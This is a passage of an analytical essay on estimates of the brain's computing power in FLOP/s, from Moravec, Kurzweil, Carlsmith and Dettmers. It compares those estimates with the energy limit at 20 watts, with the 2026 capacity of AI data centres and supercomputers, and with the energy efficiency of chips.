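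The firing rate accounts for much of the disagreement between estimates. Kurzweil's 200 calculations per second in each connection correspond to a recovery time of five milliseconds, so 200 is closer to the fastest rate a neuron can sustain than to its average. In 2003, Peter Lennie used the energy consumed by each spike to estimate an average of about 0.16 spikes a second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. At one spike a second, Kurzweil's estimate falls from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second.

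The low firing rate reduces the total only if synapses require no computation between spikes. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. At 1,000 steps a second and one operation per synapse per step, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and shorter steps take more. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds. If such precision were common in the brain, the total would be much higher, though Carlsmith suspects that it is rare.

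Modelling when a neuron fires also takes computation: about 10,000 FLOP/s with a simple model, and about a million with the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which simulates the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. For 10¹¹ neurons, that makes 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning, which changes the strengths of the synapses, probably adds a small multiple. In today's AI systems, a learning step takes about as much computation as running the network forwards once, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted expected learning in the brain to add a similar overhead. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy each, so he expects them to add little.

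Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, objects that futurologists compare numbers of transistors and neurons, although a single neuron processes information in a vastly more complex way than a transistor. Loeb is right that a neuron does more than a transistor, and AMD's MI455X already has nearly four times as many transistors as the brain has neurons. But Carlsmith's range allows each neuron at least 100 FLOP/s for firing alone, and up to a million, and each operation uses a circuit of several thousand transistors. The stronger form of Loeb's objection is that even a million FLOP/s per neuron may be too few.

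The best evidence for that comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. A branch can produce spikes of its own as well as pass signals along. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of one neuron from the cortex, and needed seven layers to predict its spikes to the millisecond. By Carlsmith's count, that network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. But Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network might work as well. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Also, a system can take a lot of computation to predict without being able to do that much computation itself, as with a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast.

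Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave a reason to expect that modelling dendrites takes little extra computation. Simulating a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear function, such as a threshold, to the total takes 1,010 operations, counting one per addition and ten for the function. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own function before the cell body combines the results, the total is 1,120. Because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, the number of operations can rise by a factor of about 11 at most. The weakness of the argument is that both models process every input at every step. If synapses require computation only when a spike arrives but the branches need updating a thousand times a second, the branches could easily account for most of the computation.

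### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and multiply. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He treated it as detecting edges and motion, each of which had taken about 100 calculations in his experience with robot vision. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and people can distinguish about ten separate images a second. So the retina does

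10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10⁹ calculations per second

Moravec put the brain at 75,000 times the retina's weight, rounded this to 100,000, and arrived at 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The retina does more than this. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Two more recent artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes take about 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s for each output cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. For a million cells, that makes 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses, so scaling up by these ratios gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

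Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight, with good reason. The first network needs about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per cell when it predicts the ten or so cells of a typical experiment, but only 10⁷ when it predicts 2,500, because the cells share nearly all of the computation. In addition, Moravec estimated the computation needed for a task, whereas the newer networks reproduce the output of particular cells, including any part of it that has no use.

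Image-recognition networks allow a similar calculation for the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. A network that roughly matched people at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories used about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at ten images a second. The whole brain would then perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s if sorting photographs is a ten-thousandth of what it does, or 10¹⁶ if it is a millionth, but nobody knows the fraction. The visual cortex also does more than sort photographs. In mice, it responds to the animal's own movements and to where the animal believes it is in a maze. Similar networks scored 40 to 45% lower on a set of photographs designed to avoid the biases of the usual sets.

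### Limits from energy and communication

The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the Landauer limit is 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also a ceiling on the brain's operations. If each one overwrites an 8-bit number, the ceiling falls to about 8 × 10²⁰. (Sandberg published a higher ceiling of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016, but with a Landauer limit of 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is what the formula gives if one uses a base-10 logarithm by mistake.)

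A 1998 study by Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times as much energy per bit as thermodynamics requires. Taken at face value, that estimate lowers the ceiling to between about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷, close to the range obtained by counting signals. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay arguing that the brain is close to its practical limits, offers an explanation for the extra energy use, estimating that an analogue multiplication with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charge carriers.

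The ceiling applies to what the brain itself does. A digital computer could need more operations than the ceiling to imitate a physical process that uses almost none of the brain's energy, as it does with the hurricane. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but thinks the required FLOP/s are unlikely to exceed the ceiling, partly because the other methods give lower estimates.

The last method estimates the brain's computation from its communication. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike arriving at a synapse as a step along one link of a network, and counted between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ steps a second. Computer scientists test supercomputers on a similar task, and the few machines AI Impacts compared performed about 1.7 billion steps a second for every trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between 10¹⁶ and about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.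 But at that ratio, a supercomputer can do nearly 600 calculations in the time it takes to follow one link. The brain may well devote far more of its resources to communication, and at one calculation per link the same count gives only 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

### Estimates since 2020

Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain's performance of tasks plausibly takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. These estimates assume a computer with enough memory and the right software, which may be very hard to create. He warns that the people he talked to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

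Much of the recent literature borrows the number, so agreement between recent papers is weak evidence that it is right. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises the same figure by one to two orders of magnitude on the ground that the brain is very efficient. Its estimate for the hardest tasks is 10²⁴ operations a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of a factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and settles on 10¹⁶, but says the question "has no canonical answer".

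*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) calculates higher figures. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations and by a maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 a second, which gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A second method gives 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The first method assumes that every neuron fires at its maximum rate, which no real brain has the energy to do. With Carlsmith's 0.1 to 1 spikes a second instead, the same formula gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

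| Estimate | Method | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by weight | 10¹⁴ |
| Kurzweil (2001) | Synapses × fastest firing rate | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Simulation of firing neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| AI Impacts | Communication | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | Mainly synapses × average firing rate | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | Neurons × fastest firing rate | 9 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁸ |
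| Dettmers (2015) | Neurons as convolutional networks | 10²¹ |
| Landauer limit at 20 watts | Energy ceiling | at most 7 × 10²¹ |

Estimates of the brain's memory vary less, though still by a factor of more than 100. Storing about 5 bits in each of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses takes 60 to 600 terabytes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 1,000 terabytes. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich reported that storing the synapses in his brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more than he had, so the program regenerated them at every step. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest artificial networks at 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers that people often compare with synapses. At one byte each, 10¹² parameters take up one terabyte.

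### Dettmers's 10²¹

Dettmers's 2015 estimate helps the sceptics most. He rejected Kurzweil's figure as out of date because it ignored processing inside dendrites, and instead modelled each neuron as a small convolutional network. Such a network slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across its input, multiplying the values it covers. The input is the neuron's synapses over the last five time steps, and the filter represents its dendrites and their branches, also over five steps. A spike in a branch roughly corresponds to the step in which such networks keep only the largest of several neighbouring values.

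The cost is the size of the input multiplied by the size of the filter, the number of neurons and the number of steps per second:

86 billion neurons × 200 per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 steps) × (5 × 50 branches × 5 steps) = 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Dettmers believed that the cerebellum, a dense structure at the back of the brain, does almost all of this computation. It has most of the brain's neurons, and its Purkinje cells are very large, with about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites each. Dettmers gave each Purkinje cell a filter of 10 × 1,000 × 5. By the same multiplication, the roughly 100 million Purkinje cells need 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, nearly half the total, although they are only about 0.1% of the neurons. The 50 billion small granule cells that send them signals, with about 15 inputs each and a filter of 3 × 4 × 5, need less than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

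Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that Dettmers's formula multiplies quantities that a simulation would add. It includes a separate operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, even though most synapses are nowhere near most branches and a branch needs only a summary of activity elsewhere in the neuron. Adding 10,000 synapses to 250 branches, instead of multiplying them, reduces the work by a factor of about 240. Byrnes also disputed the two factors of five for time, because a program can keep a running state for each neuron and update it at each step without going back over its history, which saves up to a factor of 25. He took off roughly another factor of ten because most synapses are silent most of the time, and arrived at an estimate about 50,000 times lower than Dettmers's.

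That would leave about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate, because he was arguing against one number and considered the true computing requirement an open question. He also acknowledged that the most brain-like vision programs he knew of needed a lot of computation. One needed 512 linked processors for about 24 hours to learn from roughly 1,000 short film clips.

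Critics have also objected to the figure of 200 per second. Dettmers described it as the average neuron's firing rate, but they pointed out that the real average is below one per second. The objection has less force if the figure means time steps, since a simulation may need to update a neuron that isn't firing. But 200 steps a second is inconsistent with the model's window of five steps, which Dettmers chose by dividing the time people take to recognise an object into video frames at 30 a second. Running the model at 30 steps a second lowers the total to 1.6 × 10²⁰, while keeping 200 steps a second and lengthening the window to cover the same time would raise it.

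The energy ceiling is a more serious problem. The total of 1.075 × 10²¹ is already about a sixth of it, and Dettmers says the true figure must be higher. His division of the work makes this worse, because the cerebellum uses less than a tenth of the brain's energy, or under 2 watts. If it performed nearly all of those operations, each would use less than 2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is below the minimum needed to erase one bit. So the operations in the formula cannot correspond one for one to irreversible steps in the tissue. A computer may still need that many operations for a faithful simulation, but that is only the first meaning of "brain level". When a reader suggested working backwards from the brain's energy use, Dettmers replied that this could give very good estimates.

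Dettmers defended his figure as a lower bound because it leaves out learning, chemical signalling inside the cell, changes in gene activity, electrical connections between neurons, and glia. Byrnes replied that engineers who want a machine to do what the brain does must reproduce its method but can leave out most of the cellular machinery that carries it out. He offered this as an intuition, not a proof. Ten years after Dettmers, Zanichelli and colleagues still say that one of the main unanswered questions is which biological details are necessary. Even the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons and a wiring diagram available since 1986, has no complete working model. Models now reproduce particular behaviours, and the obstacle has been missing data more than computing power.

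Dettmers also thought it arrogant to assume that engineers will find better algorithms than the brain's. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have made them as efficient as it could. He considered the assumption unfalsifiable, because building a machine with better algorithms would prove it but nothing could refute it. In reply to the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds, he agreed that a machine need not copy every detail of the brain, but said the question is how much it must copy.

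The argument from evolution is reasonable, but it only concerns how efficiently the brain uses a limited supply of food. The brain also had to be made of slow, unreliable cells, fit inside a skull, and evolve from the brains of earlier animals, while a computer designer works under different limits. Using a thousand neurons to keep one noisy quantity steady might be as efficient as cells allow, but a chip could store that quantity as a single number. One study found that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons followed only about ten independent variables. Even if Dettmers's figure were a sound lower bound on the computation needed to simulate the brain, it would not be a lower bound on the computation needed to do what people do.

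### What AI systems do, and with how much

Since 2015, the performance of AI systems on tasks has provided direct evidence. Carlsmith's 2020 report listed solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, as examples of what the brain can do. By late 2026 the strongest AI models often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day, and they have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

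A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. *Hostages* gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters for the largest networks, so each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ to 2 × 10¹² operations. Producing 50 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as people speak, takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This is at the low end of Carlsmith's range and at least ten million times less than Dettmers's figure.

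This is only a rough guide. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed, but chips in practice reach only a fraction of their peak speed, so more hardware is needed. Hard problems may also take many copies of a model working at once, though it would take 1,000 copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each to reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and ten million to reach 10²¹.

For any task that an AI system does as well as an expert, the computation it uses is enough for that task, however much the expert's brain uses. This is relevant to the third meaning of "brain level". It is very weak evidence about the second, because the model may reach the same answer by a different method that needs less computation, as Deep Blue did. It is no evidence of how much computation is needed to simulate neurons, or to do tasks that AI systems still do badly. Dettmers pointed out this last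 limitation in 2015 when discussing image recognition. He wrote that a program could name more objects in photographs than most people can, but that a person looking at an unfamiliar plant can tell how much water it needs and whether it is young or old. That was a fair criticism of programs that only labelled pictures, but it has much less force against systems that do a wide range of expert work.

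Machines compare least favourably with the brain in learning. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it reads, so training on the 10¹³ tokens in *Hostages* takes 6 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 30 years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10²⁴. By this count, training a model takes 6 to 60 times as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years, though the uncertainty about the brain is larger than this difference. The gap in reading is much clearer, since a person meets 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, at least 10,000 times fewer than the model, though people also learn from everything they see and do. Carlsmith counts learning new things among the tasks the brain performs, but an estimate based only on the computation needed to run a trained model leaves it out. Nobody knows whether learning as much from so little text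 would take more computation or only a better method.

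## Machines built from many chips compared with the brain

No single chip has to supply all the computation in these estimates. A machine's speed is

total speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of the peak achieved

and a minimum transistor size limits only the peak speed per chip. A brain has to fit inside one skull, but the owner of a full data centre can put up another building.

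Owners of AI supercomputers have relied heavily on adding chips. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading machines became about 2.5 times faster each year, because each chip got about 1.6 times faster and each machine had about 1.6 times as many chips. Even if chips had stopped improving in 2019, the growth in their number would have made the machines about ten times faster every five years. Systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 xAI had one with 200,000.

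### Chips per brain

AMD's MI355X accelerator, released in 2025, has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At that speed, one accelerator exceeds the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to do what the brain does. Reaching the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would take 40 accelerators, and reaching Dettmers's estimate of 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would take 430,000.

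Those counts hold only if every chip runs at its peak. A reader commenting on *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* assumed that training a large model achieves 40% of the 16-bit peak, which is within the 20 to 70% that Epoch AI cited for training. At 40%, meeting the three estimates takes one chip, 100 chips and about 1.1 million chips.

To compare these numbers with the chips that companies own, it helps to have a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. One H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic and half as many in 16-bit. The chip in the example is therefore worth about 2.5 H100s, and 430,000 of them are worth about 1.09 million. (The 16-bit conversion is fair for most chips now in use, but it flatters Nvidia's new Rubin, which is more than four times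 as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.)

In late November 2026, one site was large enough. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, or about 584,000 of the example chips. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is next with 1.019 million, slightly too few, and the three sites after that have about 800,000 each. Sites with worse chips can also exceed the lower estimates. Huawei, which export controls have largely cut off from TSMC, has a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Horinger site's peak is roughly 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit, a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's range.

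All the AI chips sold have much more combined computing power than any one site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The chips sold had a combined 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, about 18 times Dettmers's estimate for the brain. That peak also exceeds the 6.7 × 10²¹ bit erasures a second that the Landauer limit allows a 20-watt brain.

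The total has grown a lot since then. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracked had 15.8 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the tracked sites held 44% of the world's AI computing power in September. If that share was the same in November, the world total was about 36 million H100-equivalents.

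Chipmakers can now supply 430,000 accelerators within three months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped nearly twice that number, about 800,000 of Google's TPUs. Together they were equivalent to 2 million H100s, so each was about as fast as the example chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had already sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s and 201,000 B200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a combined 16-bit peak slightly above Dettmers's figure.

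At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, 430,000 chips would cost about $15 billion, not counting the buildings, networks and power supply. Companies are already spending far more than that, and Epoch AI expects total spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

The sceptics' transistor limit barely changes these numbers. The illustrative chip with 5-nanometre gates reached 3.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so matching Dettmers's estimate would take about 290,000 of them. With gates of zero length, the chip reached 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the count falls to about 256,000. The limit therefore adds about 35,000 chips, or roughly four days of TPU shipments at the late-2026 rate.

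### From one accelerator to a data centre

The fastest machine on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, is LineShine in Shenzhen. It has 13.8 million Chinese-designed processor cores and no accelerators. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), it kept first place on the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

That score comes from High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves a huge set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Every equation involves every unknown, so the processors can do a lot of arithmetic on each number they fetch, which keeps them busy. LineShine reached about 80% of its theoretical peak of 2.736 exaflops, as IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports.

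A second test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), demands much more of a machine's memory and network. Its equations resemble those used to simulate heat spreading through a solid, where each point depends only on its neighbours. The processors fetch many scattered numbers and do little arithmetic on each. LineShine leads this ranking too, with 22.00 petaflops in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), but that is only 0.8% of its peak.

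The table compares LineShine with one of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, a rack of 72 of them, and Colossus 2. The last three columns show each machine's achieved speed divided by each of three estimates of the brain's computation. The 40% share is the assumption from the example, while the shares for LineShine are measurements.

| Machine | Number format | Peak FLOP/s | Share of peak achieved | FLOP/s achieved | ÷ 10¹⁵ | ÷ 10¹⁷ | ÷ 1.075 × 10²¹ |
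|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Rubin accelerator | 16-bit | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 40% (assumed) | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.0000015 |
| One rack of 72 Rubins | 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 40% (assumed) | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 115 | 1.2 | 0.0001 |
| LineShine, on HPL | 64-bit | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 80% | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2,200 | 22 | 0.002 |
| LineShine, on HPCG | 64-bit | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8% | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 22 | 0.22 | 0.00002 |
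| Colossus 2 | 16-bit | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 40% (assumed) | 5.8 × 10²⁰ | 580,000 | 5,800 | 0.54 |

By these figures, a single accelerator exceeds 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a rack exceeds 10¹⁷, so matching the brain would take at most one rack anywhere in Carlsmith's range. Observer reports that Nvidia's first quarter of Rubin production shipments brought in nearly $20 billion.

It is less clear whether Colossus 2 reaches Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹. In 16-bit arithmetic, its peak speed exceeds the estimate, but 40% of the peak is only about half of it, and even 70% would be slightly short. In 8-bit arithmetic, which Carlsmith guesses is precise enough for synapses, the peak doubles to 2.9 × 10²¹, and 40% of that is just above the estimate. No single site clearly reached 10²¹ in 2026, but the shortfall is a factor of about two, and the sites now planned are more than twice as large.

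The choice of number format matters as much as the choice of machine. Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has more than 4,000 MI355X accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026), its peak is 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) gives it an HPL score of 220.79 petaflops, about 70% of the 64-bit peak. Lux's peak speed is thus 126 times as high in 4-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, the format used for the Top500 ranking.

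LineShine gains much less from short formats because its processors are general-purpose. It came fourth on a version of HPL that does most of the arithmetic in lower precision and then corrects the answer, reaching 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its ordinary HPL score.

### Dettmers's dates, eleven years on

In his 2015 post, Dettmers argued that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. He started from 0.58 petaflops, the HPCG score of China's Tianhe-2, then the fastest supercomputer. Reaching 1.075 × 10²¹ flops from there requires a speedup of about 1.9 million times, or nearly 21 doublings. His three dates, 2037, 2053 and 2078, correspond to one doubling about every 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0 years.

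The forecast has held up well on his own benchmark. LineShine's 22.00 petaflops is 38 times the 2015 figure, which is 5.2 doublings in eleven years, or one every 2.1 years. Under the fast scenario, the score would have been about 840 petaflops by mid-2026, compared with 39 under the middle scenario and 7 under the slow one, so the actual score fell between the middle and slow scenarios. At the average pace since 2015, the fastest machine would reach Dettmers's figure around 2059.

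Even that may be too early, because the HPCG record has risen by only 38% in about six years, from the 16.00 petaflops that Japan's Fugaku scored in 2020. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that the November list had just 27 new machines, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993, because most new hardware is going to AI data centres. All 500 machines together reach 19.57 exaflops on HPL, which is still only 1/55 of 1.075 × 10²¹.

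The answer is the opposite for AI data centres. By Epoch AI's count, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. That took its 8-bit peak past 1.075 × 10²¹, eleven years before the earliest of Dettmers's dates. Colossus 2 passed the same figure in 16-bit arithmetic later in the year. A site running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would need about 2.7 million H100-equivalents to reach it. Epoch AI expects a data centre in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to have 3.5 million in November 2027. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than in Dettmers's most optimistic scenario.

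Colossus 2's 8-bit peak is about 130,000 times LineShine's HPCG score. The gap between LineShine's HPCG score and its own peak accounts for a factor of 124. If the chips in Colossus 2 gain as much from 8-bit arithmetic as those in Lux, the number format accounts for another factor of about 63, which leaves a factor of about 17 for the amount of hardware. So most of the disagreement is about what to measure, although the hardware matters too. Dettmers expected scientific supercomputers to stay the largest machines, but companies spent far more on AI data centres than governments ever had on supercomputers.

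Whether HPCG or the AI figures are the better measure depends on what "brain level" means. A program that imitates every neuron has to pass signals between widely scattered cells, most of them silent at any moment, so HPCG may well be the fairer guide to its speed. Dettmers's estimate, however, treats each neuron as a small convolutional network. Accelerators run such networks efficiently because most of the work is multiplying large blocks of numbers, which they can do in short number formats. A machine that only has to perform the brain's tasks can use whatever method suits its hardware, as today's language models do. In both of these cases the AI figures are the better guide, and judged by them, Dettmers was too pessimistic by at least a decade.

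Kurzweil's hardware forecast, by contrast, was far too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023. At $34,000 for an H100, $1,000 bought about 6 × 10¹³ per second in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly 340 times less. Machines with the computing power he predicted did exist by then, but they were large clusters that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Much of the growth he expected from cheaper computing came instead from larger budgets.

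### What a FLOP/s total leaves out

Chips with the same peak speed can differ a lot in how much work they get through. Epoch AI has built an index that estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs AI agents, based on its arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the capacity of all AI chips sold rose 4.6 times on this index between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while their 8-bit peak rose 2.6 times. Peak speed understated that year's progress, but it will probably overstate the next step. Rubin's 8-bit peak is about 3.5 times that of its predecessor, the GB300, but its capacity on the index is only 2.2 times as high. The index is an estimate, and when Epoch AI tested a GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, the chip delivered about half of the predicted throughput.

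A data centre may also not be a single machine. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. Several companies, including SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic, share Colossus 2. Sites typically draw only 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because some chips are idle or under maintenance. These limits weaken the comparison with Dettmers's figure, which would take nearly all of the largest site working on one problem. They matter little for the lower estimates, since even 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes no more than 100 of the example chips, and AI companies routinely run single programs on far more.

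The operations being counted also differ, even between computers. Multiplying two 64-bit numbers takes 2,809 one-bit products, compared with 16 in a common 8-bit format. LineShine's 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second are 64-bit, so they involve far more calculation than the same number of 8-bit operations on an accelerator.

The gap between a chip and a synapse is even wider. Estimates of the brain's computing power also depend on how its activity is converted into FLOP/s, and these conversions differ by far more than the speeds of any two machines on the TOP500.

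A total in FLOP/s also doesn't measure what a machine's software can do. In the table, Colossus 2 has the computing power of 580,000 brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but that does not mean it does the work of 580,000 people. LineShine reaches 22 times the top of Carlsmith's range when it runs HPL, a program that only solves a set of equations.

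## Energy, memory and communication as limits

Engineers can build a bigger machine by adding chips, but every chip needs electricity, data and a link to the others. Limits on any of these could keep a machine below human-brain level even if transistors kept shrinking.

### The energy of one operation

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per operation. An accelerator that draws 1 kilowatt and reaches 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s uses 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules, 20 times as much. The comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, which in Carlsmith's range runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The accelerator is 5 times as efficient as the brain at the bottom of that range and 2,000 times less efficient at the top.

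Physics allows chips to use far less power. If an operation takes 10,000 switches, and each switch uses the 100 k_BT needed for reliability, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 4 watts, compared with the accelerator's 400.

Much of the difference comes from the transistors. In *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculated that one of today's best nanosheet transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules per switch (an attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules), roughly 100 times the minimum. Its gate has a capacitance of about 64 attofarads, so it holds about 280 electrons at 0.7 volts, but about five would be enough at the thermal limit.

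The wires use a similar amount of energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the capacitance of on-chip wires at about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has hardly changed in fifteen years because it barely depends on the wire's size. They estimate that each transistor in Nvidia's H100 has about 240 nanometres of wire to charge, which takes 24 attojoules at 0.7 volts. Adding 31 attojoules for the gate and multiplying by 10,000 switches gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, close to the H100's actual figure. The wire length is probably too high, because the estimate assumes that wires use all of the chip's power. The average spacing between transistors suggests a length nearer 100 nanometres.

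Leakage, which started the argument about 5 nanometres, accounts for very little of the power used by chips with fin-shaped transistors. An H100 built with the leaky transistors of the early 2000s would waste about 520 watts when idle. With fin-shaped transistors, the same calculation gives about a hundredth of a watt.

Reading from the memory chips beside a processor takes about 5 picojoules per bit, or 40 per byte. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), current accelerators can do about 300 operations in the time they take to fetch a byte. At full memory speed, these reads add about 0.13 picojoules to each operation, a third of the accelerator's 0.4 picojoules.

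An H100 chip draws 700 watts, but Epoch AI puts its peak demand in a data centre at 1,700 watts once the network, supporting processors and cooling are included. NVIDIA acknowledges in *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* that cooling and losses in the racks can leave only about 60% of the electricity from the grid for useful work.

### How far conventional chips can still improve

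Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient processors could become under the present approach. They counted the energy for switching transistors and charging wires, and left out leakage as negligible. They set a lowest and a highest plausible value for each input: 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation, 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, and a supply of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. They then drew values at random from these ranges many times.

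The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The result is uncertain by a factor of five either way, so the true limit could be anywhere from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

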